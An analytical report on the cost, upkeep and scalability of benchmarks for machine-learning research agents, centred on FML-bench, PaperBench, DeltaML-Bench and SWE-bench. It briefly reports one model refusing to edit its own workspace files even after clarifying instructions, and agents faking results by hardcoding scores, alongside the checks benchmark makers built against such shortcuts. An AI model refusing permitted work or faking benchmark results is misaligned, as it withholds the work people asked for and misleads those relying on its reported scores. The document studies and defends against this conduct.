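A benchmark's makers pay to build it only once. PaperBench gives the clearest estimate of that cost, which can be roughly compared with the cost of using the benchmark. If each of its 20 rubrics takes 50 hours to write and an hour costs $100, the rubrics cost $100,000. Starace and colleagues estimate that running an agent based on o1 costs $400 per paper, so one pass over all 20 papers costs $8,000, plus $1,320 for grading. Eleven passes would therefore cost about as much as writing the rubrics. Their main experiment had 18 passes, three for each of six models, although some of those models may have been cheaper than o1.

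Running the agent and grading the result are separate expenses. Grading in MLE-bench takes very little computation because it only compares a file of predictions with the answers. But one pass over the 75 contests takes 1,800 hours on a graphics processor, and o1-preview also read 127.5 million tokens (pieces of text) and wrote 15 million. One pass over 1GC-7RC takes at most seven hours.

Reusing a repository's evaluator can make a benchmark easier to extend, but it doesn't reduce the time needed to run it. The May 2026 version of FML-bench allows 100 experiments of up to 40 minutes on each of 18 tasks, so a full run could take up to 1,200 hours, which may be too expensive for many groups.

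Upkeep gets less attention, perhaps because most of it happens after the paper is published. Public contests and papers end up in the training data of new models. Chan and colleagues found that GPT-4's base model could recite several rows of one well-known Kaggle dataset, and they suggest adding new contests regularly. They also expect to revise their difficulty ratings as tools improve. Most of the papers in PaperBench have code online, so future models may have learned parts of the solutions. A rubric that took weeks to write could then lose much of its value, and so could a task built from a popular repository.

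New agents can also require changes to a benchmark. Kampa and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes mistook the files in its own workspace for untrusted code and refused to edit them. They added a paragraph to every agent's instructions explaining that the files were the agent's own, but Opus 4.7 still refused in one run. Fixes like this are made in the shared framework, so the work doesn't grow with the number of tasks.

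Another risk is relying on outside services. Zhang and colleagues used the original competition test sets in MLRC-Bench wherever they could, in some cases through an online leaderboard. They avoid making new test sets this way, and the scores stay comparable with human ones, but whoever runs the leaderboard could take it offline.

### What the money buys

One benefit of a separately written evaluator is that its metric can fit the question. The rubrics in PaperBench give partial credit, so they can distinguish an agent that writes correct code but runs out of time from one that misunderstands the paper. The Code-Dev variant shows how much a cheaper evaluation can miss. Grading an attempt costs about $10, but for o1 the correlation between Code-Dev scores and full scores is only 0.48, so the Code-Dev score accounts for less than a quarter of the variation in the full score (0.48² ≈ 0.23).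 Starace and colleagues describe Code-Dev as a noisy preliminary measure.

Human results make a score easier to interpret. Starace and colleagues recruited eight people who had or were working towards a PhD in machine learning. On three papers, the best human attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours of work, compared with 26.6% for o1. On four papers, o1 led in the early hours but hardly improved after the first hour, and the humans overtook it after about a day. A comparison with a fixed baseline would not have shown this, because it doesn't track human progress over time.

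These comparisons have flaws. The people in PaperBench could use AI assistants, and after the first week only the best of the three attempts at each paper continued. In MLE-bench, agents compete against entries that are sometimes ten years old, and they can use methods that the entrants didn't have. Medals are therefore easier to win now, even for an agent no better than the average entrant.

More importantly, comparing agents with humans doesn't require a task-specific evaluator. Anyone could give the forgetting task in FML-bench to ten researchers for a day and score their code with the evaluator in the repository. This would take the researchers' time and little else. Competitions have an advantage only because thousands of people have already done the work for free.

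Benchmark makers can also protect their scorers against shortcuts. Starace and colleagues copy each replication to a fresh machine and run it again, so that an agent gains nothing by writing the expected numbers into a file. They also searched the logs for visits to forbidden websites, including those hosting the original authors' code, and disqualified 10 of 646 runs. Kampa and colleagues evaluate every model outside the agent's workspace, using a clean copy of the scoring script.

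Neither group claims that this is enough. Starace and colleagues say they can't rule out loopholes in a rubric with hundreds of criteria, and 1GC-7RC shows how much freedom an agent has without touching the scorer. On the segmentation task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 built a model that makes three predictions for each image, two of them from flipped copies, and returns the average. This is an accepted technique that the rules allow, and it improved the score. But the evaluator treats the average as a single prediction, so readers can't tell from the score whether a gain came from a better network or from averaging its predictions.

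A reliable scorer can also be used for training. Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, use the score on a task as a reward and adjust the language model's weights to increase it. For a developer, this may justify spending more on an evaluator than a benchmark alone would. Flaws in the scorer also matter more in this setting, because training will tend to reinforce any shortcut that the scorer rewards.

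### Do individual evaluators limit growth?

Zou and colleagues' complaint is easiest to assess if we separate the evaluator from the rest of the task. The task template in *MLToolBench* has fields for the objective, the starter files, the data, the rules for splitting it, the metric, the baseline, the definition of success, the files the agent may edit and the budget. An evaluator computes the metric and applies the definition of success. The benchmark's makers have to fill in the other fields wherever the scoring code comes from.

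FML-bench also requires manual work for each task. Zou and colleagues supply the repository, lists of files to change and code to protect, a task description, the commands that run the experiment, the baseline's score and the metrics to improve. They also need an adapter for the repository's output. The native evaluator replaces the scoring script, but somebody still has to write the description, measure the baseline and decide what to protect. Protecting code may be harder in a large repository than in MLAgentBench, where the scoring script sits in a folder that the agent never sees.

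The sizes of the benchmarks don't support the complaint either. MLE-bench has a separate grader for each contest and still has 75 tasks. Zou and colleagues' own comparison table lists MLE-bench as scalable and MLAgentBench as not scalable, so individual evaluators can't fully explain the difference. *MLS-Bench* (2026) has 140 tasks, each with its own codebase, at least three strong baselines and at least three settings for testing the agent's method. *Verify Less, Evolve More* (2026), which uses 30 of those tasks, describes a separate scoring specification for each one, with its own baselines and performance bounds.

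Automating more of the work restricts the choice of tasks. DSBench creates its tasks automatically from a template, and Chan and colleagues point out that this leaves out contests whose data doesn't fit. They ported each contest by hand to keep the unusual ones. A benchmark that accepts only repositories with a convenient evaluator would also save work by narrowing its choice of tasks, and might end up with the problems that are easiest to score.

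The complaint is stronger for PaperBench, where the evaluator was the bottleneck. A benchmark will grow slowly if every task needs a rubric that takes weeks to write. But PaperBench needs rubrics because it tests the replication of a whole paper, and native evaluators would not solve that problem. Starace and colleagues found that the original authors' code is often incomplete or contains bugs, and they don't expect it to get a perfect score on their rubrics.

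Zou and colleagues also object to starter code that a benchmark's makers have written by hand or forced into a fixed format, and this seems the better argument. Rewriting competition code into one layout, as Zhang and colleagues did for MLRC-Bench, takes much more work than writing a script that computes accuracy. A benchmark that runs each repository in its original form avoids the rewriting, as long as the old code still runs.

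## How does an existing repository become a benchmark task?

To run a repository in its original form, a benchmark needs a way to start the experiment and a way to read the result. Both are hard to provide because researchers usually write code to produce the results in one paper, and they have little reason to follow the conventions of another group working on another problem.

The experiments in the original eight FML-bench tasks vary widely. The representation-learning code has to train two models in turn before it can measure anything. The privacy code trains a classifier and attacks it, using other trained models for reference. The data-efficiency task involves hardly any training, because the network that produces the features stays frozen and the agent changes only the rule for classifying them. In the February 2026 revision, Zou and colleagues report that a step on this task took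 one to three minutes, compared with 23 to 43 minutes for representation learning.

Repositories also differ in their script names, the arguments those scripts accept and whether they save results as plain text or structured files. A benchmark could avoid these problems by accepting only repositories that have a training script with a standard name, train in a single stage and need no special arguments. Zou and colleagues criticise earlier benchmarks for assumptions like these, which would exclude a lot of research code.

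### Command lists and adapters

FML-bench lists each task's training and evaluation commands in order, and an experiment consists of running the whole list. The representation-learning task may need more commands than the data-efficiency task, but the shared framework can handle both the same way.

After the commands finish, an adapter converts the repository's output into a standard record, so the repository can keep saving results in its own format. This works because most machine-learning experiments end with the same kind of result, the value of some metric on some dataset.

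The agent receives the command list, the task description, the repository's complete code, lists of the files to change and the code to protect, the baseline's score, and the metrics to improve.

Zou and colleagues instruct Claude Code to run the commands exactly as written, without changing their order or arguments. If a command fails, Claude Code must repair the code rather than the command. Arguments often set the dataset or the length of training, so an agent that could edit them might improve its score by training for ten times as long. This rule doesn't prevent that completely, since some of the same settings may also appear in files the agent can edit.

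DiscoBench, a benchmark for agents that discover new learning algorithms, breaks a codebase into modules. A configuration file determines which modules keep their original code and which ones the language model has to write. A codebase with four modules could in principle provide 15 tasks, since each module can be kept or rewritten and at least one has to be rewritten (2⁴ − 1 = 15). However, somebody has to divide the code into modules first. FML-bench avoids that work by leaving the repository as it is.

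### Converting DomainBed

DomainBed, the repository behind the coloured-digit task, is fairly easy to turn into a benchmark task because its developers built it for comparing methods. Ecosyste.ms' *Welcome to DomainBed* reproduces their instructions, which list more than 30 methods and 11 datasets. The repository has separate scripts for downloading the data, training a model and collecting results.

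DomainBed's full comparison trains tens of thousands of models, far too many for an agent that has to run 100 experiments. The benchmark's makers therefore have to select a small part of it: one method (empirical risk minimization, or ERM), one dataset (ColoredMNIST) and one set of images for testing. The repository's training script has an argument for each choice.

From there, the conversion goes roughly as follows:

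1. Install the repository in its own software environment and download the images.
2. Run ERM without changes and record its accuracy on the test images, which was 0.225 in the February revision.
3. Write down the command that repeats this run.
4. Decide which files the agent should work on and which it must leave alone.
5. Write an adapter that finds the right accuracy in DomainBed's output and saves it in the standard record.
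6. Write the task description.

The specification below illustrates what the result might look like. Its field names come from the template that Zou and colleagues published with the February revision, and its values show how someone could fill in the template for DomainBed.

```
TASK_DESCRIPTION:        Improve on ERM on ColoredMNIST. Raise accuracy
                         on the unseen images and maintain it on the
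                         familiar ones.
STARTER_FILE_PATHS:      domainbed/algorithms.py
READONLY_PATHS:          domainbed/datasets.py, domainbed/scripts/,
                         adapter.py
COMMAND_LIST:            1. python3 -m domainbed.scripts.train
                            --algorithm ERM --dataset ColoredMNIST
                            --test_env 2 --data_dir data --output_dir raw
                         2. python3 adapter.py raw results
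ORIGINAL_BASELINE_RESULTS_PATH:  baseline/final_info.json
TARGET_METRICS:          test_accuracy        (baseline: 0.225)
TARGET_DATASETS:         ColoredMNIST
OPTIMIZATION_DIRECTION:  higher
MAX_ITERS:               100
RESULT_DIR:              results
```

The adapter is probably only a few lines long, but the benchmark's makers have to choose which set of images and which point in training to use, because DomainBed logs accuracy on each set at intervals during training. An adapter that reports the best accuracy during training will give higher scores than one that reports the final accuracy.

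If a benchmark keeps validation and test scores separate, as FML-bench has since May 2026, its designers must also choose where the validation images come from. DomainBed offers three options, according to Ecosyste.ms: images like the training ones, images from a set used for neither training nor testing, or images like the test ones. The native evaluator can compute all three scores. In this task, colour is a better guide than shape in the training images, so validation on similar images would favour code that relies on colour, which is the problem the agent is supposed to fix. Validation on images like the test ones would favour better code, but it would also give the agent feedback about a kind of image that is meant to be unfamiliar.

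### One step of an agent

Suppose that the agent starts with a sensible idea. Colour is a less reliable guide in one of the two training sets than in the other, so a network that relies on colour should make more mistakes there. ERM pools the two sets and minimises the average error, which means it ignores the difference between them. The agent decides to penalise that difference:

quantity to minimise = average error + 20 × (error on set A − error on set B)²

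Suppose a network using only colour misclassifies 10% of set A and 20% of set B, while a network using only shape misclassifies 25% of each. Ordinary training leads to the colour network because its average error is 0.15 rather than 0.25. With the penalty, the colour network's total rises to 0.15 + 20 × 0.01 = 0.35, while the shape network's total remains 0.25, so training should now lead to the shape network.

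To test this, the agent edits the ERM code in `algorithms.py` to compute the two errors separately and add the penalty. The existing ERM class has to contain or use the new code, because the command still contains `--algorithm ERM`. If the agent wrote a separate class and left ERM unchanged, the experiment would still run, but it would measure the baseline again. AIDE made similar mistakes in FML-bench, and fixed commands probably make them easier to make.

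The agent runs the two commands. The first trains the network, and the second produces the standard record, which might show an accuracy of 0.41. The instructions for Claude Code require the agent to save a copy of its changed files and the logs, read the result, and delete the results folder so that it can't mistake an old score for a new one. The agent then plans its next change. If the training command crashes, the attempt still counts as one of the 100 steps.

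The idea in this example already appears in DomainBed, whose Variance Risk Extrapolation method penalises differences in error between training sets in much the same way.

### The shared framework of May 2026

The first version of FML-bench left much of the routine work to the agents. Claude Code had to run the commands, count its steps, keep backups and log its start and finish times. For the May 2026 version, which compares search strategies, Zou and colleagues moved this work into the shared framework.

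| | First version | May 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Editing code | each agent's own tools | one shared editor |
| Running experiments | each agent's own setup | the shared framework |
| Counting steps | Claude Code kept its own count | the framework counts runs of the validation command |
| Files the agent may change | any file that the makers have not protected | only files on a list |
| Time limit | two hours for the baseline's training and evaluation | 40 minutes for a validation run |

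The shared editor is deliberately simple: the agent describes a change in ordinary language, and a single call to the language model turns the description into code. The model rewrites the whole file if it is shorter than 500 lines and replaces only particular passages if it is longer. The editor can't look up other code or test whether the new code runs, so the agent may have to use a step to discover a typing error. A modern coding agent would normally catch many such errors before starting an experiment.

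Calls to the language model for planning, editing or updating the agent's notes don't count as steps. Zou and colleagues chose this rule so that agents wouldn't lose part of their budget by thinking longer between experiments. The rule allows token use to vary widely. OpenEvolve, an agent that keeps a population of programs and develops the better ones, used an average of 0.93 million tokens per run, while the first version of The AI Scientist used 2.29 million. Token use and scores were almost uncorrelated in these experiments (the correlation was −0.005).

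The framework also shows every agent its results in the same form. After each step, it displays the main metric, whether higher or lower is better, and whether the code has broken any of the task's constraints. Without this shared format, an agent that is better at reading log files might have an advantage.

Replacing a list of protected files with a list of editable ones reduces the risk that an agent will inflate its score by editing a file the benchmark's makers forgot to protect, but it can also block a good idea that requires editing a file they forgot to list. The makers therefore have to anticipate which parts of the code a researcher might want to change, which is difficult if the purpose of the task is to find something unexpected.

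The 40-minute limit on each experiment makes the benchmark practical to run, because 100 steps take at most 67 hours plus the agent's inference time. At two hours per experiment, they would take more than eight days. In practice, the six agents averaged between 27 and 32 hours per run.

### What the makers decide by hand

The interface doesn't specify what makes a good task. The ten tasks that Zou and colleagues added in May show some of the choices involved.

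| Task and repository | Baseline method | Baseline's score | Conditions that the makers chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization, DomainBed | ERM with a pretrained network | accuracy 0.863 | four styles of image, each held out in turn |
| Data efficiency, USB | FixMatch | accuracy 0.079 | 200 labelled images and about 49,800 without labels |
| Representation learning, Solo-learn | Barlow Twins | accuracy 0.490 | 200 passes through the training data |
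| Continual learning, PyCIL | iCaRL | accuracy 0.595 | a memory of 2,000 old examples |
| Causality, gCastle | NOTEARS | 71 errors in the causal graph | 50 variables and 500 samples |
| Robustness, OpenOOD | maximum softmax probability | detection score 0.930 | the network must recognise when an image is of an unfamiliar kind |
| Privacy, Opacus | DP-SGD | accuracy 0.588 | a fixed limit on how much the model may reveal about its data |
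| Fairness, Fairlearn | logistic regression | gap of 0.173 between groups | balanced accuracy must hold up |
| Unlearning, Open-Unlearning | gradient ascent | 166.8 on a logarithmic scale | the language model must remain useful |
| Federated learning, PFLlib | FedAvg | accuracy 0.453 | 20 data holders with different mixes of images |

The makers choose a baseline method and then have to run it themselves, because a published score may come from different data or a longer training run. Even their own measurements can change when the repositories, methods and datasets are nominally the same. Between February and May, ERM's accuracy on the coloured digits rose from 0.225 to 0.287, the fairness baseline's gap between groups fell from 0.379 to 0.240, and the causality baseline's error rose from 1.14 to 1.33. The introduction of separate validation and test data may explain some of these changes,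 but the forgetting baseline stayed at 0.271. A gain over the baseline is therefore only meaningful within one version of the benchmark.

Limits on data and training time can change the research problem. Solo-learn's methods have 200 passes through the data, which Zou and colleagues describe as a constrained budget. Under this limit, a method that learns quickly can beat one that would eventually learn better features. Learning quickly and learning better features are both reasonable aims, but a researcher with more computing power might choose the slower method.

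Almost every task needs side constraints, which are rules about what the agent may not sacrifice. In the original privacy task, the classifier's accuracy must stay within 1% of the baseline's. Without that rule, an agent could protect the training data perfectly by training a classifier that learns nothing. In the forgetting task, the network may not store old digits and train on them again, because that would avoid the difficulty. PyCIL's task is also about forgetting, but its network may keep 2,000 old examples because the baseline method depends on them.

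Some of the rules are vague. The February task descriptions require changes to be "fair compared to the original architecture" and to use a comparable amount of computation, but they don't always give a number. The May framework can flag a violation automatically, but only if a program can check the rule.

A rule can conflict with the objective. On the coloured digits, the agent has to raise accuracy on the unseen images while maintaining it on the familiar ones. A network that relies on shape can't get much more than 75% right on either, while one that relies on colour can do better than that on the familiar images. Switching from colour to shape should therefore lower accuracy on the familiar images, so an agent that took the rule literally would have to reject the solution that the task seems designed to encourage.

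The template only allows a metric to be marked as higher-is-better or lower-is-better, which doesn't suit every metric. In the privacy task, a good defence moves the attack's score towards 0.5, the score for random guessing. The task description in the February revision states this correctly, but in their results Zou and colleagues rank lower scores as better. The AI Scientist, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, came first with a score of 0.175, ahead of the other four combinations of agent and model, which scored between 0.481 and 0.491, close to ideal. An attacker who reversed every guess would score 0.825 against the top-ranked defence, slightly more than the 0.811 against the baseline.

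The May version corrects the problem by measuring the score's distance from 0.5. Scores of 0.175 and 0.825 would both count as 0.325, and the agent has to reduce that number. PrivacyMeter's own code computed the attack's score in both versions. The mistake was in how that score was interpreted, and reusing a native evaluator does not prevent that kind of mistake.

To combine different metrics, a benchmark's makers must state the best and worst possible values of each. Accuracy is 1 at best and 0 at worst, while distance from random guessing is 0 at best and 0.5 at worst. Three tasks use metrics with no worst possible value, such as the number of errors in a causal graph. Zou and colleagues use the baseline's score as the worst value on these tasks, and they warn that the overall average therefore mixes different scales.

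**Special cases.** The unlearning task needed the most unusual treatment. The agent has to make a small language model forget some fictional authors. A statistical test then compares the model with another that never learned about those authors, and produces a p-value. A p-value near 0 means the test can easily tell the two models apart, while a high one means it can't. The baseline's p-value is about 10⁻¹⁶⁷. An agent could improve this to 10⁻⁵⁰ and still see nothing but zeros on an ordinary display, so the makers show the logarithm:

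displayed score = −log₁₀(p)

The baseline's score is then 166.8, and the agent has to lower it towards 0. This gives the agent a target at each step, but it also affects how much credit the agent gets for partial progress. A score of 83.4 is halfway to the goal, but it corresponds to a p-value of about 10⁻⁸³, which still leaves no real doubt that the models differ.

To reach a p-value of 0.05, the usual threshold in statistics, an agent has to bring the score down to 1.3, more than 99% of the way. On average, the six agents got between 79% and 97% of the way. Only AIDE had a run that passed the threshold, at 99.3%. The other five agents' best scores look nearly perfect, but the test could still detect a difference.

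These decisions require someone who understands the task's field, although they involve little code and an experienced researcher might make most of them quickly. A programmer who had never worked on privacy could write the adapter for PrivacyMeter correctly and still choose the wrong direction for the metric.

### Adapting the agents

The agents also needed work before they could use the benchmark. For the first version, Zou and colleagues fixed compatibility problems in The AI Scientist and extended it to run experiments in real repositories. They ran AIDE through Weco, a commercial service that gave them limited control over how the agent worked and sometimes failed during a run. Claude Code needed long instructions to work as a research agent. Zou and colleagues told it never to stop before its steps ran out, but it still stopped early. The published instructions also include a reminder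 that "for this task" Claude Code must run a 100-epoch training command in the background, so this part of the setup was not completely general either.

For May, Zou and colleagues went much further. They kept the search algorithm of each agent and replaced the parts that edit code and run experiments. They also removed several other parts from every agent that had them:

- writing up the results as a paper
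- automatic reviews of the paper
- searches of the research literature
- analysis of plots by a model that can read images
- averaging over several random seeds within a step

Removing the paper-writing doesn't affect the scores, since it happens after the search is over. Removing literature searches could affect them, because looking for related work is a normal part of research. Zou and colleagues removed them because they depend on outside services whose results may vary, which would make the comparison less controlled. An agent that doesn't average over seeds is also more likely to mistake a lucky run for a better method. This could particularly affect Autoresearch, an agent by Andrej Karpathy that keeps any change that improves the validation score and discards the rest.

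Autoresearch also required a partial rewrite. The original is a set of plain-language instructions that Claude Code interprets as it runs. The group turned these into a conventional program with fixed rules for accepting changes and repairing crashes, in which the language model only supplies ideas. They also had to choose a population size and a schedule for exchanging programs in OpenEvolve so that evolution could have some effect within 100 steps. They report that The AI Scientist's first version and AIDE match the original search code line by line, while the other four agents needed more adaptation.

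Zou and colleagues acknowledge that these changes may make the agents look weaker than the original versions. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing search strategies than for choosing a finished product. Each new agent also has to be adapted, whereas a new task in the common format can be used with every agent that already works with the framework.

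## How much work does reusing a repository save?

Running a repository in its original form spares a benchmark's makers from rewriting it. In October 2025, Zou and colleagues argued that this makes a benchmark easy to expand. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. Many research repositories already train a model and evaluate it, from start to finish.
2. A benchmark can use that evaluation code as its evaluator, so nobody has to write a new one.
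3. The only new code a task needs is a small adapter for the repository's output.
4. The makers can therefore add tasks cheaply, and the benchmark can grow.

How much work reusing a repository saves depends on the alternative. In the October version's table of design goals, Zou and colleagues credited MLE-bench and DSBench with scalability, as well as FML-bench. That seems fair, because a competition, like a repository, comes with a dataset, a metric and a set of results. The saved work is therefore a reason to prefer repositories to tasks written by hand, as in much of MLAgentBench, but not to competitions.

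"Cheaply" is also ambiguous, since a task can be cheap to build and expensive to use.

### The cost of a task

A rough formula separates the costs:

total cost = framework + sum over all tasks of (setup + evaluator + checking + running)

running = agents × repeats × hours per run × price per hour

The benchmark's makers build the shared framework once. Setup means finding a repository, installing its old dependencies, obtaining the data and measuring the baseline. The evaluator term covers the scoring code, including any adapter. Checking means making sure that the task is solvable, that the score measures the right thing and that an agent can't easily fake the score. Everyone who uses the benchmark has to repeat the work of running it.

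Reusing a repository mainly reduces the work of building an evaluator. Benchmark makers still have to make the choices behind each task by hand, and checking may even take longer because they have to understand an evaluator that somebody else wrote.

Suppose a researcher spends eight hours on setup, four on the evaluator and eight on checking. If a native evaluator cuts the four hours to one, the task takes 17 hours instead of 20, which saves 15%. These numbers are invented, but the saving cannot exceed the evaluator's share of the work.

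The May 2026 version of FML-bench gives real numbers for the running term. Zou and colleagues ran six agents three times on every task, and a run took 29.55 hours on average:

6 agents × 3 repeats × 29.55 hours ≈ 530 run-hours per task

530 run-hours × 18 tasks ≈ 9,600 run-hours

That would take about 13 months on a single graphics processor. If a researcher's time costs $100 an hour, the three hours saved in the example above are worth $300. Running all six agents on the new task costs about $1,060 if a processor costs $2 an hour. The agents also use about 28 million tokens per task.

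Run time varies a lot between tasks. Zou and colleagues split the 18 tasks in half by how readily the agents' changes produced gains. A run took about 21 hours in the half where gains came easily and 38 hours in the other. Adding a task therefore takes roughly 380 run-hours if gains come easily and 690 if they don't. If a benchmark grows by adding difficult problems, its total run time may grow faster than its number of tasks.

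The first version took far fewer run-hours. In the February 2026 revision, five combinations of agent and language model made three attempts at each of the eight tasks. Runs averaged about 7.5 hours, for a total of roughly 900 run-hours. The number of tasks has since slightly more than doubled, but the run-hours have grown more than tenfold. Some of that increase is due to better data, since in the first version AIDE and Claude Code often stopped long before reaching their 100 steps.

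Running the agents doesn't have to be the largest part of the work. A group that tests one agent once needs only about 30 run-hours per task and can pick a few tasks rather than all 18. But comparing several agents reliably takes repeated runs. If FML-bench had as many tasks as SWE-bench (2,294), the May experiment would have taken about 1.2 million run-hours.

### Ten more tasks in seven months

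FML-bench has grown from eight tasks to 18, and those 18 come from 17 repositories. This is good evidence that the approach works beyond the repositories Zou and colleagues started with. The same command lists and adapters now cover problems as different as federated learning and causal graph discovery.

The growth is weaker evidence about how much work each task takes. Zou and colleagues don't report how many hours they spent on each new task, and during the same months they also rebuilt the framework and adapted six agents to it. A team could probably have written ten evaluators by hand in seven months.

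Zou and colleagues now claim less than they did in the October version, where they said a new task would need only minor adapters for its output. In the February revision, they removed that claim and the table's row for scalability. The comparison table in the May paper covers the type and number of tasks, measurements of the agents' behaviour, and whether all agents share the same tools, but not scalability.

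They don't explain why they dropped the claim, and dropping it doesn't mean they found it false. They may just have become more interested in comparing agents than in building tasks. Still, they no longer make the strongest version of the scalability argument, so evidence from other benchmarks matters more.

### From 380 repositories to 48 tasks

DeltaML-Bench shows how many research repositories are usable. Moukpe and colleagues began with Papers With Code, a website that linked papers to their code, data and reported results. An automatic filter kept about 380 candidate papers that had appeared after January 2024, had publicly available materials and used a well-defined metric.

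People then had 15 to 20 minutes per repository to install the software by following its instructions, find the dataset and check that training would start on one graphics processor. They rejected a repository if it produced a critical error such as a missing module, if they couldn't get the data, or if training seemed likely to take more than 24 hours. About one in eight repositories passed, leaving 48.

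Some of the rejected repositories may work but take 25 minutes to install or 30 hours to train. Moukpe and colleagues don't break down the rejections by cause. An engineer who allowed more time would have kept more of them. But all the papers were recent, and older code tends to be harder to install. Many repositories probably do train and evaluate from start to finish, because there are so many in total, but a benchmark's makers should expect to discard most of those they try.

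The screening itself took little time. Checking 380 repositories at 15 to 20 minutes each takes 95 to 127 hours, or two to three hours per task in the final benchmark. This supports the scalability argument, but working at that speed meant checking each repository rather shallowly.

The workers confirmed that training started, but they didn't have to confirm that it finished or that it reproduced the published result, which the benchmark uses as the baseline. One task is to improve a time-series forecasting method with a published error of 0.427. If the code gives 0.440 on the benchmark's machines, the agent has to make up the difference before it earns any credit. If the code gives 0.420, the agent scores above zero without improving anything. Zou and colleagues avoided this problem by running every baseline themselves.

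Moukpe and colleagues would have needed a lot of compute to run all 380 candidates. At the 24-hour limit, training each candidate once takes up to 9,120 hours, compared with up to 1,152 hours for the 48 methods. The limit is also longer than the agents' runs, which last at most six or twelve hours, so a repository could pass the filter even if an agent didn't have time to train the original method once.

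The filters also shaped what the benchmark covers. Of the 48 tasks, 23 involve computer vision, eight involve time series, seven involve graphs or molecules, and one involves language. The other nine use tables of data or don't fit any of these groups. A repository had to install quickly and train on a single processor, which rules out most research on large language models. The benchmark can grow, but mainly by adding research that is easy to package.

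DeltaML-Bench also has a separate scoring script for each task. The agent receives the paper, the repository, the dataset and the baseline's score. The script loads the agent's solution, calls its `evaluate()` function, validates the output and computes the percentage gain over the baseline. The scripts share an interface, so each may be short, but Moukpe and colleagues evidently didn't think an adapter on top of the repository's own evaluator would be enough.

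One reason is that an agent could write an `evaluate()` function that simply returns a good number. The benchmark therefore has several layers of checks:

- A program searches the code for suspicious patterns, such as a hardcoded result or the word "dummy".
- Another check looks for evidence of training: a saved model of at least 1 to 50 megabytes, logs of at least 10 to 200 batches of data, and an error that falls as training proceeds.
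- A language model can read the solution and judge whether its training logic is real.
- After the run, a language model grades the full record of what the agent did.

These checks are necessary because some agents faked results in a large share of their runs. The makers wrote the checks once, but the thresholds have to suit each task. A model for tabular data may legitimately take up less than a megabyte, while a file that small would be suspicious for a large image classifier.

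Moukpe and colleagues scheduled 24 hours per task twice for each combination of language model and scaffold, first as four six-hour runs and then as two twelve-hour runs. With four combinations and 48 tasks, the total was about 9,200 hours on H100 processors, close to the total for FML-bench. The agents usually finished early and, judging by their average run times, used only about 3,000 hours. Even so, Moukpe and colleagues describe computing costs as the main reason for their study's limits. They tested two families of language models and two scaffolds, and left out models with downloadable weights.

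### Harvesting tasks from software projects

The same idea has scaled much further in software repair, where SWE-bench uses each project's own tests as its evaluator. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), each problem has one set of tests that fail before a correct fix and pass after it, and another set that pass both before and after, to check that the fix hasn't broken anything else. The agent sees neither set, and it solves the problem only if every test passes.

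Newer projects have automated most of the work around those tests. Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-rebench V2*, describe a pipeline that runs without a person checking each task:

1. Collect code changes that resolved a reported issue and also added or changed tests. This gave about 580,000 candidates from 21,000 repositories.
2. Have an agent work out how to install each project and run its tests. It reads the code, tries an installation and revises its scripts until the tests run.
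3. Have a language model write a parser that turns the project's test logs into a standard list of passes and failures.
4. Run all the tests before and after the developers' fix. Keep the task if at least one test changes from failing to passing, and if three repeats give identical results.
5. Ask three language models whether the issue describes the problem well enough. Keep the task only if all three agree that it does.

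The pipeline produced 32,079 tasks in 20 programming languages, plus more than 120,000 from code changes without a linked issue. A language model wrote the problem descriptions for the second group.

The parser in step 3 does the same job as an adapter in FML-bench. In most programming languages, one or two parsers are enough for a whole repository, because developers use standard tools to run tests. The claim that only small adapters are necessary is therefore well supported in software repair.

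Badertdinov and colleagues describe SWE-smith as changing working Python code so that its tests fail, instead of using real bugs. *SWE-Universe* (2026) reports 807,693 executable tasks, drawn from about 33.3 million code changes between 2021 and 2025. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes over 100,000 tasks in 12 languages.

| Collection | Starting pool | Tasks | Repositories | Tasks per repository |
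|---|---|---|---|---|
| FML-bench, May 2026 | not reported | 18 | 17 | 1 |
| DeltaML-Bench | about 380 repositories | 48 | about 48 | about 1 |
| SWE-bench | about 90,000 code changes | 2,294 | 12 | 191 |
| SWE-rebench V2 | about 580,000 code changes | 32,079 | 3,617 | 9 |
| SWE-Universe | about 33.3 million code changes | 807,693 | 52,960 | 15 |

The starting pools aren't quite comparable, because Badertdinov and colleagues had already applied several filters before counting. The last column is more informative. A software project fixes many bugs, so benchmark builders can spread the work of setting it up over many tasks. Badertdinov and colleagues took advantage of this by focusing on active repositories in the most common languages. They kept about a fifth of the repositories, which still contained about four fifths of the tasks.

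So far, research benchmarks have needed new setup work for almost every task they add. Somebody could avoid this by installing DomainBed once and making dozens of tasks from its many methods and datasets. But those tasks would all be about generalization, and an agent that found a good trick for one might use it on the rest. Two bugs in the same web framework usually have less in common than these tasks would.

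Setup remains a problem even when the evaluator takes almost no work to create. *MEnvAgent* (2026) identifies building software environments as the slowest and most computationally intensive part of its pipeline, and deals with this by running more than 1,000 builds at once. The KAT-Coder team raised the success rate of its automatic builds from 16.5% to 57.2%, so more than four in ten attempts still failed. Failures hardly matter at this scale because there is always another repository, but a benchmark that needs one task on each of ten research problems can't discard candidates so freely.

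### Faults in the harvested tasks

Most of the large collections are meant for training agents, and a training set can probably tolerate some bad tasks. Bad tasks matter more in a benchmark, and audits have found many.

The original SWE-bench had enough flaws that OpenAI paid for a cleaner version, SWE-bench Verified, in 2024. Three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and 500 were kept, which is about ten reviews for every problem in the final set. Checking problems had become the largest part of the human work on the benchmark, whose evaluator took almost no work to build.

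The expensive review still left many faulty problems in SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, all of which its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers looked at each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. That rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited only problems that o3 found hard, but it means that at least 16% of the 500 were faulty.

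The most common fault was a test that requires one particular implementation. In one problem, the agent has to make a diagram-drawing tool read Python's type hints. The developers' fix added a function called `get_annotation`, which their tests import by name. The problem description doesn't include that name, so a correct solution that uses a different one will fail. In other cases, the tests covered several fixes, but the description mentioned only one.

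OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, and later audited that as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that investigator agents working with a researcher found 200 of the 731 public tasks broken, and human engineers found 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation. It attributes part of the problem to the fact that developers write tests to check one specific change and don't try to cover every correct way of making it.

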